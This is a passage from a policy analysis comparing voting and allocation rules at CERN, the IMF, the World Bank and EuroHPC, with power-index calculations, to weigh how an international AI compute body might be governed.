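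Equal votes were controversial at CERN, and outside observers pushed for weighted ones, according to Forethought. The terms of the Convention suggest why the large contributors could accept equal votes. The founders were all European states, and no member today pays much more than a fifth of the budget. The Council may also cap any one state's share of a programme's funding. The founders did take contributions into account when deciding how the Convention would enter into force, requiring ratification by states that covered at least 75 percent of contributions and included Switzerland, the host.

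CERN's purpose is also narrow. The Convention limits it to high-energy particle physics and related research, excludes work for military requirements, and requires it to publish its results or make them generally available. A government that loses a vote over the next experiment still gets the findings, and it can withhold information if it thinks sharing would harm its security. Being outvoted therefore seldom threatens a country's industry or military.

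AI compute meets few of these conditions when members are deciding who may train the most capable models. The members would include rivals, and one or two of them might supply most of the chips. A particle accelerator has few uses outside physics, but the same computing cluster can run a climate model, train a commercial product or help to develop a weapon. Machine time is also harder to share than experimental data, because thousands of physicists can analyse the same collisions, while a chip busy with one laboratory's training run is not available for another's.

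Publication would not solve the problem either. If a compute body required every user to release its trained model, states that lost a vote would still share in the benefits, much as they do at CERN. But release might be the worst possible outcome for a model that could help someone build a biological weapon. If the body kept such a model secret, control over who trained it and who could use it would become extremely valuable, and large suppliers would have good reason to refuse equal votes.

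A smaller pool could adopt voting rules much closer to CERN's. If friendly states bought a cluster for open research in medicine or climate science, excluded military and commercial work, and capped each state's contribution at about a fifth of the total, the largest contributors would risk little by accepting one vote per state. They would risk more if the permitted uses later expanded, so they would want a high threshold for changing the pool's purpose, such as the unanimity CERN requires to amend its Convention.

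Proposals for a "CERN for AI" use the laboratory's name for joint AI research, one of the seven institutional models in *International AI Institutions*. The review does not choose between consensus and simple majority, whereas at CERN two thirds of all members must approve a new programme. A proposal that copied CERN's equal votes but not its members' choice of programmes or its financial majority would protect its main suppliers far less than CERN protects Germany.

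Forethought tentatively thinks that Western allies could accept weighted votes in a joint AI project. It notes that the United Kingdom and the Netherlands have joined organisations in which they hold few votes, such as the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, where they have about 3 percent and 1 percent. It concedes that governments may tolerate this only in lending institutions, or only where members make substantial financial contributions. A joint AI project would not be a lending institution, but its members would probably make substantial contributions.

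## The International Monetary Fund's votes by economic size

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) lends to countries in economic distress and has 191 members, far more than CERN or ITER. It assigns each member a quota based loosely on the size of the member's economy. The quota determines how much money the member must provide, how much it can normally borrow, its share of any reserve assets the IMF creates, and how many votes it has beyond the basic number every member gets. A compute body that copied this system would tie each member's contribution, machine time and votes to one number.

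### From economic size to votes

Members agreed on the present quota formula in 2008. It combines a country's shares of four world totals:

(0.50 × GDP + 0.30 × openness + 0.15 × variability + 0.05 × reserves)⁰·⁹⁵

Forethought defines the formula's four terms. GDP is a weighted average, with 60 percent of the weight on GDP at market exchange rates and 40 percent on GDP at purchasing power parity, which adjusts for lower prices in poorer countries. Openness is the sum of what a country pays to and receives from the rest of the world for goods, services, income and transfers. Variability is how much its receipts and capital flows fluctuate, and reserves are its foreign currency and gold. A country with 20 percent of world GDP and 10 percent of the world total for each of the other three terms scores 15 before the exponent is applied. The exponent slightly narrows the gaps between countries,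 so a country with 20 times another's score gets about 17 times its share. The IMF then rescales the results to add up to 100 percent.

The formula guides negotiations but doesn't determine their outcome. Actual vote shares still differ substantially from the formula's results, according to *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (Petróczy, 2026).

A member has one vote for every 100,000 special drawing rights (SDRs) of its quota. The SDR is the IMF's unit of account and was worth about $1.30 at the end of 2024. Every member also currently has 1,452 basic votes. Ethiopia's quota of SDR 300.7 million, for example, gives it 3,007 votes, and basic votes bring its total to 4,459 (Yaregal, 2026, *IMF Gives Ethiopia and Other Members Until November to Approve 50% Quota*). Basic votes make up a third of Ethiopia's total and nearly all of Tuvalu's, but less than 0.2% of the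 United States' 831,394 votes.

Basic votes used to shrink as a share of total votes whenever quotas grew, as the G-24 (2024), a group of developing countries, complained. The 2008 reform package raised the number of basic votes and fixed their share of the total. Kurz (2016) puts that share at 5.502 percent in *Computing the Power Distribution in the IMF*.

On 30 April 2025, the United States had 16.49 percent of the IMF's votes, Japan 6.14, China 6.08, Germany 5.31, France and the United Kingdom 4.03 each, and Italy 3.02. These figures come from the appendices to the IMF's annual report, which begin with *Appendix I. International Reserves* (2025).

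### Three majorities and one veto

Most daily business, including loans to individual countries, needs only a simple majority, according to the Congressional Research Service. Investment decisions and some other financial matters, such as the charges on loans, need a 70 percent majority. Changing quotas or amending the IMF's treaty needs 85 percent.

Any member with more than 15 percent of the votes can block a decision that needs 85 percent. The United States has about 75,000 more votes than that, and no other member has half its share. Unlike the vetoes at the UN Security Council, the US veto is unwritten and depends on the threshold. Amendments needed only 80 percent until 1978, when members raised the figure to 85. By then the US share had fallen to about a fifth, so the United States would soon have lost its veto under the old threshold.

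The United States cannot block an ordinary loan with the same 16.49 percent alone. Approval takes just over half of the votes cast, and the other members hold 83.51 percent, so the United States would need allies with roughly another third of the total. It may still have informal influence over who gets loans.

Groups of countries can also block decisions by voting together. Germany, France, the United Kingdom and Italy together have 16.4 percent of the votes. Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa have 14.1 percent, just short of a veto. With Egypt, Ethiopia, Indonesia, Iran and the United Arab Emirates, which later joined their BRICS group, they have 16.8 percent, slightly more than the United States.

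Treaty amendments also require a double majority. Three fifths of the members must agree, as an IMF account of the 2008 reform explains, so any 77 of the 191 can block an amendment, however few votes they have.

### One director for many states

Each country has a governor on the Board of Governors, usually its finance minister or the head of its central bank. The governors normally meet once a year and delegate most business to an Executive Board of 25 directors, which meets several times a week. Seven directors represent a single country each: the United States, Japan, China, Germany, France, the United Kingdom and Saudi Arabia. The other 18 represent groups of countries called constituencies, which range from the pair of Russia and Syria to a group of 17 African states.

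Directors cannot split their votes when the members of a constituency disagree. Dominica, for example, shares a director with Canada, Ireland, Jamaica and eight other states. Canada has about two thirds of the group's votes. If Dominica opposes a loan that the director supports, its 1,567 votes still count in favour, which is worse for its position than having no votes. Dominica can ask the director to report its objection to the Board and look for another constituency at the next election, but it cannot withdraw its votes from a single decision.

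States that lead a constituency gain much influence from this. The Netherlands has 1.76 percent of the votes, but the director it shares with Belgium and 14 other countries casts 5.46 percent, more than Germany's director. Petróczy mentions an earlier study that criticised constituencies for giving small European countries too much influence. By contrast, three directors representing 45 African states together cast 4.6 percent.

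Nine directors can pass a loan without the other 16. The directors for the United States, Japan, Germany, France and the United Kingdom, and for the four constituencies led by Italy, by Canada, by the Netherlands and Belgium, and by the Nordic states, together have 52.8 percent of the votes that directors can cast. They could therefore pass a loan even if the directors for China, India and Brazil all objected.

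The Board rarely holds formal votes because it tries to reach consensus. According to the IMF, the Managing Director chairs the Board, and the directors work largely from papers that management and staff prepare. A government that wants a loan for an ally therefore depends first on the staff, who negotiate the terms with the borrower and bring the proposal to the Board.

### How power departs from vote share

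With the 188 members that the IMF had in 2015, there were about 4 × 10⁵⁶ possible combinations of yes votes, far too many for a computer to check one by one. Kurz got exact Banzhaf and Shapley–Shubik indices by counting the combinations according to their total votes. His program begins with no members and adds them one at a time. When a member with *w* votes joins, the number of combinations with a total of *x* becomes

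*c*(*x*) + *c*(*x* − *w*)

The first term counts the combinations without the new member, and the second counts those with it. When the table is complete, the program removes each member in turn and counts the combinations of other members that its votes would bring up to the threshold. The member is decisive in these cases. The Shapley–Shubik index also depends on how many members have already joined, so for that index the program must track the size of each combination. The Banzhaf calculation took less than three seconds and the Shapley–Shubik calculation less than seven minutes.

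Kurz's results for 2015, in percent, were:

| Member | Votes | Banzhaf, 50% threshold | Shapley–Shubik, 50% threshold | Banzhaf, 85% threshold | Shapley–Shubik, 85% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 16.74 | 24.26 | 19.53 | 2.85 | 18.93 |
| Japan | 6.23 | 5.49 | 6.25 | 2.85 | 6.51 |
| Germany | 5.81 | 5.17 | 5.80 | 2.85 | 6.02 |
| France and UK, each | 4.29 | 3.89 | 4.22 | 2.84 | 4.31 |
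| China | 3.81 | 3.46 | 3.73 | 2.83 | 3.80 |

Under a simple majority, both indices give the United States more power than its share of the votes. They disagree sharply when a decision requires 85 percent of the votes. The Banzhaf index then gives Japan almost as much power as the United States, although only the United States can block a decision alone. If members vote at random, those in favor extremely rarely hold 85 percent of the votes, and when they do, it is nearly always by a small margin. Almost all of these combinations would fall below 85 percent without Japan, and all of them would without the United States, so the two members are decisive in almost the same number of cases.

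The Shapley–Shubik index gives more weight to very large coalitions, in which Japan is often dispensable and the United States never is. It therefore seems better for measuring veto power in a body that decides by supermajority. Petróczy prefers the Banzhaf index for the IMF, citing evidence that the Shapley–Shubik index understates the largest member's influence when a few members have many votes and many have very few. That may be right for simple majorities, but it is hard to accept for an 85 percent majority, where her Banzhaf figures are 2.90 percent for each of the United States, Japan, China and Germany.

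Petróczy mainly asks which threshold would bring power closest to vote share. She calculated Banzhaf indices for all 191 members at every threshold from 50 to 87 percent. The American index fell from 23.26 percent at a simple majority to 16.93 percent at a threshold of 58 percent, close to the country's 16.49 percent of the votes. Across all members, power was closest to vote share at 58 or 59 percent, depending on how she measured the distance. An older rule of thumb, the average of one and the square root of the sum of the squared vote shares, gives about 61 percent.

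A compute body could therefore reduce its largest member's power without taking away any of its votes, but fewer projects would pass. About half of all combinations of members can pass a decision at a bare majority, but only 26 percent can at a 58 percent threshold. Petróczy also takes the vote shares as the standard of fairness, so her threshold would reproduce any flaws in them. The United States would also have no veto at 58 percent, which would presumably matter more to it than its Banzhaf index.

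### An 85 percent threshold in the example body

Suppose the example body needed 85 percent of the votes to approve a project. A, with 50 percent, and B, with 20 percent, could each block a project alone because each has more than 15 percent. The other five members have 30 percent between them. To approve a project, A and B would need at least 16 of those 30 percentage points, which they could get from C and E, for example, or from D, E and G.

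| Member | Votes | Shapley–Shubik, simple majority | Shapley–Shubik, 85% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 85.7 | 35.2 |
| B | 20 | 2.4 | 35.2 |
| C | 10 | 2.4 | 11.9 |
| D | 8 | 2.4 | 6.9 |
| E | 6 | 2.4 | 6.9 |
| F | 4 | 2.4 | 1.9 |
| G | 2 | 2.4 | 1.9 |

A and B now have equal power, because A's extra 30 votes don't help it once B can block a decision. B gains a lot, while F and G lose slightly, even though the stricter rule might seem to protect them. Since A and B are rivals, each could block the other's training runs, and a project would need to be harmless or useful to both to be approved.

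A constituency can change this result. If D, E, F and G shared a director, that director would cast 20 votes and could block any project. A, B and the director would each have a third of the power, and C would have none, since its 10 votes could no longer change any outcome. G would belong to a group with a veto, but if D chose the director, G might have no more say than Dominica.

Under the IMF's combination of thresholds, ordinary projects would need a simple majority and only rule changes would need 85 percent. A could then approve its own laboratory's run with one partner, and B could not block it. B could still stop A from rewriting the membership rules to exclude B. A rival power might accept this arrangement if it joined mainly for access, but not if it joined to restrain A.

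### Votes by installed compute

GDP is a poor guide to who has the chips. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that in May 2025 the United States hosted about three quarters of the computing performance of the large AI clusters in its data, and China about 15 percent. The data covered perhaps 10 to 20 percent of the world's total, and the shares have probably moved since. Still, they are good enough for a rough calculation. If the IMF kept its basic votes and distributed the rest by installed compute, the result would be:

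| Members | IMF votes now (%) | Votes by installed compute (%) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 16.5 | 70.9 |
| China | 6.1 | 14.2 |
| The other 189 members together | 77.4 | 14.9 |

The United States alone could pass any decision that needed a simple majority or 70 percent of the votes. For an 85 percent decision, it would need another 14.1 percentage points, which could come from China alone or from nearly all of the other 189 members. China could not block such a decision without support from some of those members, and they could not block it without China. The United States and China together would have enough votes to amend the treaty, but an amendment would also need the approval of three-fifths of the members.

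An error of one percentage point in the estimate would change these results. If China had 16 percent of the compute instead of 15, it could veto decisions that require 85 percent of the votes. If the United States had 74 percent instead of 75, it would fall just short of the votes needed to pass 70 percent decisions alone. No available measure of compute is that accurate, so members would be arguing over tenths of a point that nobody could verify.

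If votes depended on computing capacity, governments would also have to agree on what to count. An American company's data centre in Norway could add to either country's votes, depending on whether the rule followed location or ownership. National statistics offices publish GDP, but companies and armed forces often keep their chips secret. Members would have a reason to exaggerate their capacity if the body shared out machine time, and to hide it if the body capped training. The rule would also reward governments with votes for installing more chips, which is awkward if the agreement is meant to slow the build-up.

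Counting only the chips that members commit to the pool would avoid some of this, because the body could inspect and meter them. But a great power could then choose its own voting strength by deciding how many chips to commit, and it could keep its best ones out of the pool.

### Why the weights change so slowly

The IMF must review its quotas at least every five years, but a review need not change any member's share. In April 2017, the United States had 16.53 percent of the votes, Japan 6.16 percent and China 6.09 percent, according to the IMF's *Appendix IV. Executive Directors and voting power* (2017). Eight years later, none of these shares had changed by more than 0.04 percentage points. Emerging and developing economies now produce 60 percent of world GDP but have 40 percent of the votes, as Boston University's *The IMF’s 17th General Review of Quotas Needs a New Formula* points out.

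Members last agreed to realign the voting shares in 2010. The change did not take effect until January 2016, mainly because the US Congress had not approved it. It raised China's share from 3.8 percent to about 6.1 percent. The American share fell by only a quarter of a percentage point and stayed above 15 percent, so the United States kept its veto.

The sixteenth review, the latest to be completed, left members' shares unchanged. In December 2023 the governors approved a 50 percent increase in every quota, which would raise the total from SDR 476.4 billion to about 715 billion. The increase takes effect only when members with 85 percent of the quotas consent. The United States had not ratified it by April 2026, according to the Bretton Woods Project's *IMFC chair’s summary analysis Spring Meetings 2026* (2026), and Yaregal reported in August that the Executive Board had moved the deadline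 again, to 15 November 2026. If every other member had been able to increase its quota without the United States, the American share would have fallen to about 12 percent and the United States would have lost its veto.

The seventeenth review is due to finish in 2028. Lawder reported that under the 2023 deal, members promised to find a new formula that would give more votes to large emerging economies such as China, India and Brazil. The U.S. Treasury agrees that any realignment must rest on a new formula, so votes will not be realigned until members agree on one. Nordquist and Christoph (2024), in *Governance Reforms of the Bretton Woods Institutions*, name American and Japanese reluctance to raise China's share as one of the main obstacles. In its guiding principles, the IMF (2026) calls for shares that better reflect the world economy but warns against "excessive change" in any single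 review.

The delay would do more damage in a compute body, because compute grows much faster than GDP. Suppose that each year B doubled its machines and the other six members increased theirs by half. In five years, the longest gap the IMF allows between reviews, B's share of the pool would rise from 20 percent to 51 percent. B would still have 20 percent of the votes, and under an 85 percent rule A could block any increase.

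B could then press its case by refusing to add machines until it got more votes, or by starting its own pool. It might also lend machines to the body on terms it could cancel. The IMF already relies partly on voluntary loans from members, which bring in money without changing anyone's votes. These loans keep the IMF funded, but they also widen the gap between members' votes and the contributions that were supposed to justify them.

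Drafters could instead have a published formula update the votes every year unless members with 85 percent of the votes opposed it. A would then need allies to stop a revision, whereas under the IMF's rules it could stop one alone. To avoid sudden losses of power, drafters could limit the change in any member's share to, say, two percentage points a year, though B would then need more than 15 years to get from 20 percent of the votes to 51. The definition of compute would also need protection at least as strong as the formula's, since a majority that could decide which chips counted as compute would have little need to change the weights.

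## World Bank lending and whether influence steers the money

The World Bank weights its members' votes much as the IMF does, but its board approves individual projects, as a compute board would. The Bank publishes a record of its loans going back to 1947, so researchers can test whether countries that please its largest shareholder get better treatment.

### Votes in the Bank's two main funds

The main lending arm, the International Bank for Reconstruction and Development (IBRD), lends mostly to middle-income countries. Members have one vote for each share of its capital, plus their basic votes. They review the shareholdings every five years, according to the Bretton Woods Project's *The World Bank shareholding review* (2025). The International Development Association (IDA) makes grants and cheap loans to the poorest countries, and its votes depend largely on contributions.

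The table shows the seven largest IBRD shareholders. The IBRD figures are for April 2026 and come from the World Bank's *Subscriptions and Voting Power of Member Countries*. The IDA figures are for the end of 2025 and come from the World Bank's *Voting Power of Member Countries* (2025).

| Member | IBRD votes (%) | IDA votes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 15.98 | 9.56 |
| Japan | 6.88 | 8.43 |
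| China | 5.75 | 2.51 |
| Germany | 4.09 | 5.38 |
| France | 3.75 | 3.92 |
| United Kingdom | 3.75 | 6.95 |
| India | 2.95 | 2.96 |

The 76 countries that receive IDA's money have only 15.3 percent of its votes.

Approving a project takes half of the total votes, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The World Bank*. The United States has far less than that, and even the G7 countries together have only 39.5 percent at IBRD and 39.3 percent at IDA. The United States also cannot block a loan alone, although its IBRD share is large enough to veto changes to the charter.

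### How a loan reaches the board

Bank staff identify a possible project, plan it with the borrowing government, appraise the plan and negotiate the terms before the loan goes to the 25 directors. Management has controlled this process since 1947, when John McCloy refused to become the Bank's president unless the board reduced its control. Denly (2021), in *Institutional Autonomy and Donor Strategic Interest in Multilateral Foreign Aid*, recounts the episode and cites research showing that the board almost never rejects a loan.

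Formal votes are also rare, as Forethought notes, because management has little to gain from submitting a project that would be voted down. A director who objects to a project will probably achieve more by raising the objection with staff during preparation than by voting no at the end.

By 1981 the United States had voted against 112 loans because of the borrowers' human rights records, but the board had rejected none of them. Congress also requires the American director to oppose some projects, such as those for palm oil and steel, that would compete with American producers. *Do Domestic Politics Shape U.S. Influence in the World Bank?* (Kersting and Kilby 2016) reviews research showing that loans still pass routinely without American support. It also cites a study by Kristina Daugirdas, which concluded that Congress's opinions can influence which projects management brings to a vote. American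 opposition may therefore keep some projects off the agenda, even when the United States is certain to lose the vote.

### More projects for countries with temporary seats

Ten countries at a time hold elected seats on the UN Security Council, for two years each, and they cannot serve consecutive terms. As with American aid, a jump in lending during these terms would suggest political favour. Using data on 157 countries from 1970 to 2004, Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland (2009) found in *Development aid and international politics* that elected members received more World Bank projects, after allowing for economic and political factors and for country and year effects. The increase came mainly in the second year of the term, which fits the time projects take to prepare.

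The size of the loans did not rise. Staff may have approved small projects or brought forward ones that the country would have received anyway, so the political favour may have been worth less than one would infer from the number of projects. Governments also choose when to campaign for a Council seat, and some may do so when their standing with donors is already improving.

A seat on the Bank's own board appears to bring a country more money. *Corporate Governance at the World Bank and the Dilemma of Global Governance* (Kaja and Werker, 2010) compared lending to developing countries before, during and after their time on the board. Countries with a seat could expect more than twice as much IBRD money as those without one, an average of $60 million more a year. The difference grew when demand for IBRD loans was high, particularly for countries in the most influential seats. The paper found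 no significant effect on IDA lending.

Board seats are not assigned at random either. A constituency may choose a country to hold its seat because that country's economy and borrowing are growing, and comparing the years before and after it joins the board only partly corrects for this. Luongo's test at the IMF is cleaner because two groups of African states there rotate their board seats in a fixed order, so a country can't get its turn early by becoming more important. Applying the same method to World Bank loans would show how much of the extra lending Kaja and Werker found comes from the seat itself.

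### Faster loans and fewer conditions

Staff can also help a country by preparing its projects faster. Kilby (2013), in *The political economy of project preparation*, found substantially shorter preparation periods for countries that are geopolitically important, especially to the United States. The Bank does not systematically publish the date on which staff begin a project, so Kilby had to estimate it. Under the Bank's newer numbering system, staff give each project the next free number when they first spend time or money on it. Projects with neighbouring numbers therefore began at about the same time. The model is

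approval date = *a* + *g* × project number + *v* + *u*

The first two terms give the earliest date the board could have approved the project, and *v* is the error in estimating that date. The last term, *u*, is the extra preparation time, which may depend on the country's politics as well as the project.

Kilby's 2011 draft of the paper covers more than 3,600 loans that the Bank's board approved for 119 countries between 1994 and mid-2010. A typical loan took 528 days to prepare. Preparation was 126 days (about a quarter) shorter for countries one standard deviation closer to the United States in UN votes that the US government considered important. A country whose projects take a quarter less time can get four approved in the time another country gets three. Preparation was also 97 days shorter for members of the Security Council and 52 days shorter for countries with a seat on the Bank's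 board, though the board result was only marginally significant. For comparison, a loan one standard deviation larger than average took 82 days longer.

These estimates have several weaknesses. The method made it hard to include separate effects for each year, so unrelated trends could account for part of the correlation. The Security Council result depended on counting membership two or three years before approval and lost significance with shorter lags. Countries that voted with the other G7 governments seemed to wait longer, though favoritism by those governments should have shortened the wait. Kilby attributes this to the overlap between American and other G7 votes.

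*Pleasing the Principal* (Clark and Dolan 2020) examines what countries must do to get loans, rather than how fast they get the money. It covers 595 loans from 2005 to 2018 that supported governments' general budgets. Before the board approves such a loan, the government must carry out certain policy reforms. Clark and Dolan counted these conditions and compared each country with itself over time. When a country moved one standard deviation further from the United States in its UN voting, it faced about 5 percent more conditions, covering 10 percent more policy areas. The gap between the closest and most distant voting positions in the data corresponded to about 30 percent more conditions, or three extra on a loan that would otherwise have ten.

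That effect is modest, and the result for the number of conditions is somewhat fragile. It was no longer significant when the analysis included an effect for each year, or when it excluded loans with missing data, which made up more than 40 percent of the total. The result for policy areas remained significant in both tests. Security Council seats, seats on the Bank's board and American aid had no significant effect on conditions.

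### Weak effects and the staff's own ratings

Other researchers have found less influence. *Corporate Influence in World Bank Lending* (Malik and Stone, 2018) examined individual projects and found no consistent geopolitical effect, but found signs of influence by American and Japanese multinational companies. *Measuring Donor Influence* (Blemings, 2022) found no effect of ties to donors, though Blemings attributed this result partly to the measure used.

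Denly argues that earlier studies left out an important variable, the ratings Bank staff give each borrower every year for economic management, structural policies, social policies and public administration. These ratings predicted lending more consistently than Security Council seats, board seats or agreement with the United States, although the political variables also had some effect. When Denly added the ratings to earlier studies of total projects, commitments and payments, the conclusions changed. Results on narrower matters, such as preparation time, generally held up.

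Staff produce the ratings, however, so the ratings may reflect some of the political influence that Denly wants to separate from them. If staff rate a country higher because they share Washington's view of its government, the rating will seem to explain a loan that politics helped to secure. Denly replies that a government would have to influence hundreds of staff in country offices to manipulate the ratings. That makes deliberate manipulation unlikely, but staff could still share Washington's view without being pressured.

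The political measures also give inconsistent results. UN voting predicts both faster preparation and fewer conditions, while American military aid has no clear effect on preparation. A Security Council seat brings more projects but not fewer conditions. Researchers can measure friendship and favourable treatment in so many ways that some results will be significant by chance. The evidence for faster handling of projects is more convincing than the evidence for larger total lending.

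### Votes, pressure or anticipation

Three mechanisms could produce these patterns. Large shareholders could use their votes on the board, their officials could press staff informally, or staff could anticipate what those shareholders want. Most of the studies measure only a country's ties and what it received, so their main results fit more than one mechanism.

One way to rule out voting power as the explanation is to look at decisions in which directors have no vote. After the board approves a loan, management controls how quickly to pay it out. Kersting and Kilby summarise earlier work by Kilby, which found that money still came faster to countries on good terms with the United States. Kaja and Werker attribute the bonus for board members more to informal norms among directors than to voting power. The same directors serve both IBRD and IDA, yet the bonus appears only at IBRD, so a vote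 alone is not enough to produce it.

Changes in American politics can help identify American pressure on the Bank. Kersting and Kilby reasoned that a president who cannot get foreign aid through a hostile Congress has more reason to work through the Bank, where the Treasury can lobby management out of Congress's sight. They divided the data from four earlier studies into years when one party controlled the White House and both chambers of Congress, and years of divided government. Signs of American influence came mainly from the divided years. Fleck and Kilby (2001), in *World Bank Independence*, also found that American influence on lending to 110 countries between 1968 and 2002 varied from one presidency to another.

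The staff's own beliefs probably wouldn't follow American elections so closely, so these results are better explained by pressure than by a shared outlook. They are less useful for showing whether the United States applied pressure or staff anticipated its wishes. Congress controls American contributions to IDA, and staff may take more care to please Washington when Congress is hostile, even if nobody asks them to. Splitting the data also leaves fewer years in each group, which makes chance differences more likely.

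Clark and Dolan think anticipation explains their results better than favour trading does. If governments were trading favours, countries on the Security Council should have got easier conditions, but they did not. In interviews, Bank staff and a former American representative recalled no request to soften a loan's terms. A country that usually votes with the United States may still get fewer conditions because staff hurry its loan through and have less time to add them. Staff may do this to protect the Bank's funding, or because they see the country much as American officials do. Americans made up a quarter of the Bank's staff between 2006 and 2015, and Indians, the next largest nationality, made up 6 percent. The Bank's headquarters is in Washington and its president is traditionally an American.

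The interviews are suggestive, but officials have reasons to forget or deny improper requests, and Clark and Dolan came up with this explanation after seeing the statistical results. Their explanation fits the model by Malis and colleagues, but records of meetings and calls between governments and staff would be better evidence, because staff who anticipate what a government wants don't need to hear from it. A compute body could also hide applicants' nationality from a random half of its assessors and compare the two groups' scores. This would show whether nationality affected the scores, but not whether pressure or belief was responsible.

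### IDA's formula

IDA leaves less to individual decisions. It uses a formula to set most of the money available to each country, and staff and the government then choose projects within that amount. For the funding period that began in 2017, a country's allocation, apart from a fixed minimum, was proportional to

(performance rating)³ × population × (income per person)⁻⁰·¹²⁵

The performance rating depends mainly on the staff's annual scores, which run from 1 to 6. Public administration counts for 68 percent of the rating, the other three policy areas together count for 24 percent, and the progress of existing projects counts for 8 percent. A country with a rating of 4 gets 2.4 times as much per person as an equally poor country with a rating of 3. Poverty matters far less, since halving a country's income raises its allocation by only 9 percent.

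The formula seems to have weakened the influence of board members. *Membership no longer has its privileges* (Morrison, 2013) found that countries on the board received more IDA money than others before 1989, but not afterwards, when staff ratings became more important. It also found no sign that board members got better ratings. The Cold War was ending at the same time, though, so the formula may not be the only cause. Andersen, Hansen and Markussen found that countries voting with the United States still got more IDA money in the 1990s. A formula may do more to stop directors favouring their own countries than to remove a bias that staff share.

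The formula still leaves room for discretion. Staff judge the scores, choose projects and decide how fast to prepare them. IDA keeps some money outside the formula for purposes such as crises and regional projects. Donors can also pay into trust funds for purposes they choose. *Trust funds as a lever of influence* finds that these funds are most effective at giving donors influence when they promote new themes outside established programmes, and that they are, surprisingly, less effective for large donors.

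Governments can also change the formula when they refill the fund every three years. According to Mohammed (2008), increasing IDA's resources requires two thirds of its total votes. Mohammed adds that management and the main donors negotiated the terms among themselves in the 1960s. The five members with the most votes now hold 34.2 percent together, just enough to block an increase. A large donor can also threaten to give less, however many votes it has.

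The exponents in an allocation formula can greatly change each member's share. Until 2014 IDA raised the performance rating to the fifth power, so a rating of 4 brought 4.2 times as much money per person as a rating of 3. If the example body allocated machine time in proportion to contributions, A would receive 50 percent and G 2 percent. If it used the square root of each contribution instead, A would receive 30 percent and G 6 percent. That change would move a fifth of all machine time away from A without a vote on any project. Members would therefore fight hard over the exponent, but only once every few years, before they knew which applications it would help.

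### Steering a compute pool without a majority

A state with far less than half the votes could steer shared compute in similar ways. In the example body, B has 20 percent of the votes, more than the United States has at the World Bank, but almost no formal power under simple majority. Suppose B hosted the headquarters and supplied much of the staff. The staff might process applications from B's friends first, ask them fewer security questions, and request more documents from a rival's laboratory, and the board would never see most of these choices.

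Agenda control may be even stronger for compute than for loans. The Bank can lend unused money the following year, but unused machine time is lost. If staff presented a complete schedule the week before a cluster became free, directors would therefore have a strong reason to approve it even if they disliked parts of it. Speed also matters more for compute, because a four-month delay may matter little to a dam project but a great deal to a laboratory racing a competitor.

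Drafters could let a minority of members force a vote on any application that staff had rejected or held for more than, say, 60 days. They could also require the body to publish the date of every application and recommendation, so outsiders would not have to infer delays from serial numbers, as Kilby did. Both measures would make it easier to notice staff favouring a powerful state, though neither would prevent it.

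The comparison with a compute body is imperfect. The United States does not borrow from the Bank, so most of the evidence concerns favours to its friends, whereas a great power in a compute pool would want machine time for its own laboratories. Kaja and Werker's result for countries that borrow from the Bank while sitting on its board may be the closer parallel. The Bank also depends less on its shareholders than a compute body would. *Borrower Government influence on World Bank Loan Conditions (2021)* points out that selling bonds to private investors gives management some autonomy. A compute body could borrow money too, but it might be unable to replace the most advanced chips if their main supplier withdrew them.

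Rivalry would also matter, because applicants with another source of compute could bargain for easier terms. There are signs of this in lending. McLean finds that China's rise as a rival donor has influenced the conditions the Bank sets, although Clark and Dolan found no significant effect of Chinese aid on the number of conditions. Rival governments would also watch a compute body's staff much more closely than most directors watch a road loan. Research on the IMF cited by Denly suggests that staff have more freedom when their main shareholders want different things. But with weighted votes and a simple majority, only A would have a veto, so A could punish staff more easily than B could, and staff who had to disappoint one of them would have good reason to choose B.

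## EuroHPC and votes over shared European computing time

The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC) already does much of what a global compute body would do, but within Europe. The EU created it in 2018 to buy supercomputers jointly with governments and allocate time on them, including time for training AI models. Its Statutes are an annex to the Council of the EU's *Council Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (2021). Under this regulation, each contributor controls its own share of the time on each machine. Members vote together only on the EU's share, so a government that loses a vote keeps its own time.

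### Members, machines and AI Factories

EuroHPC's members are the EU, the Participating States and a few industry associations. The European Commission represents the EU, and the associations have no votes. As of November 2026, EuroHPC JU's *Governing Board* lists representatives of 39 states. These are the 27 EU countries and 12 others, including the United Kingdom, Canada, Switzerland, Israel and Turkey.

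LUMI's *EuroHPC JU Extreme Scale Access call* lists four large machines open to projects that need exceptionally large allocations: LUMI in Finland, Leonardo in Italy, MareNostrum 5 in Spain and Jupiter in Germany. EuroHPC JU's *The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking* (2025) shows other current and planned machines in Luxembourg, Sweden, France, Ireland and Hungary. All EuroHPC machines must be in EU countries. A country that hosts a large or mid-range machine must normally wait five years before competing to host one of the next generation, which stops a few rich countries from hosting them all.

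The Council of the EU's *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (2024) added AI Factories to EuroHPC's work. An AI Factory combines a supercomputer suited to training large AI models with a data centre and specialists who help users. It is intended for start-ups, other companies, universities and public bodies. Only projects for "trustworthy and ethical" AI in line with EU values are eligible, so whoever interprets those words has some control over access.

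### Votes on the Governing Board

The Commission and each Participating State each have one representative on the Governing Board. They try to reach consensus before they vote. The Commission has 50 percent of the votes and must cast them as a block. The states share the other 50 percent, in proportions that depend on the type of decision. The table includes the EU's 2026 changes for AI Gigafactories, a larger type of facility.

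| Decision | States that vote | Support needed besides the Commission's |
|---|---|---|
| Access rules for the EU's time; new members; Executive Director | All 39, equally | Half the states (20) |
| Plans to buy machines; choice of hosts | The 27 EU states | 55 percent of them (15), with 65 percent of their population |
| Tenders for one machine; its transfer or sale to another owner | States that contributed to it, in proportion | Half of the states' votes |
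| Research, skills and network programmes | All 39 equally, then the 27 EU states | 55 percent of all states (22), then the same majority as for hosts |
| Gigafactory plans, choice of operators and access rules | The 27 EU states | Same majority as for hosts |
| Matters concerning a gigafactory's public oversight body | States that contributed to it, in proportion | Half of the states' votes |

Decisions on a single machine formally require 75 percent of all votes. The Commission holds 50 percent, so even with its support, a decision needs at least half of the contributing states' votes. ITER also weights votes by contribution, but EuroHPC calculates the states' weights separately for each machine. Absent members always count as opposed, so a boycott cannot make a decision easier to pass, whereas at WAICO it could.

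The Commission can block any of these decisions but cannot pass one alone. By contrast, it takes 20 states to block a change in the access rules. Thirteen EU states can block the choice of a host for a machine, and so can a smaller group with more than 35 percent of the EU's population, such as Germany, France and Italy. The 12 members outside the EU have no vote on the choice of host.

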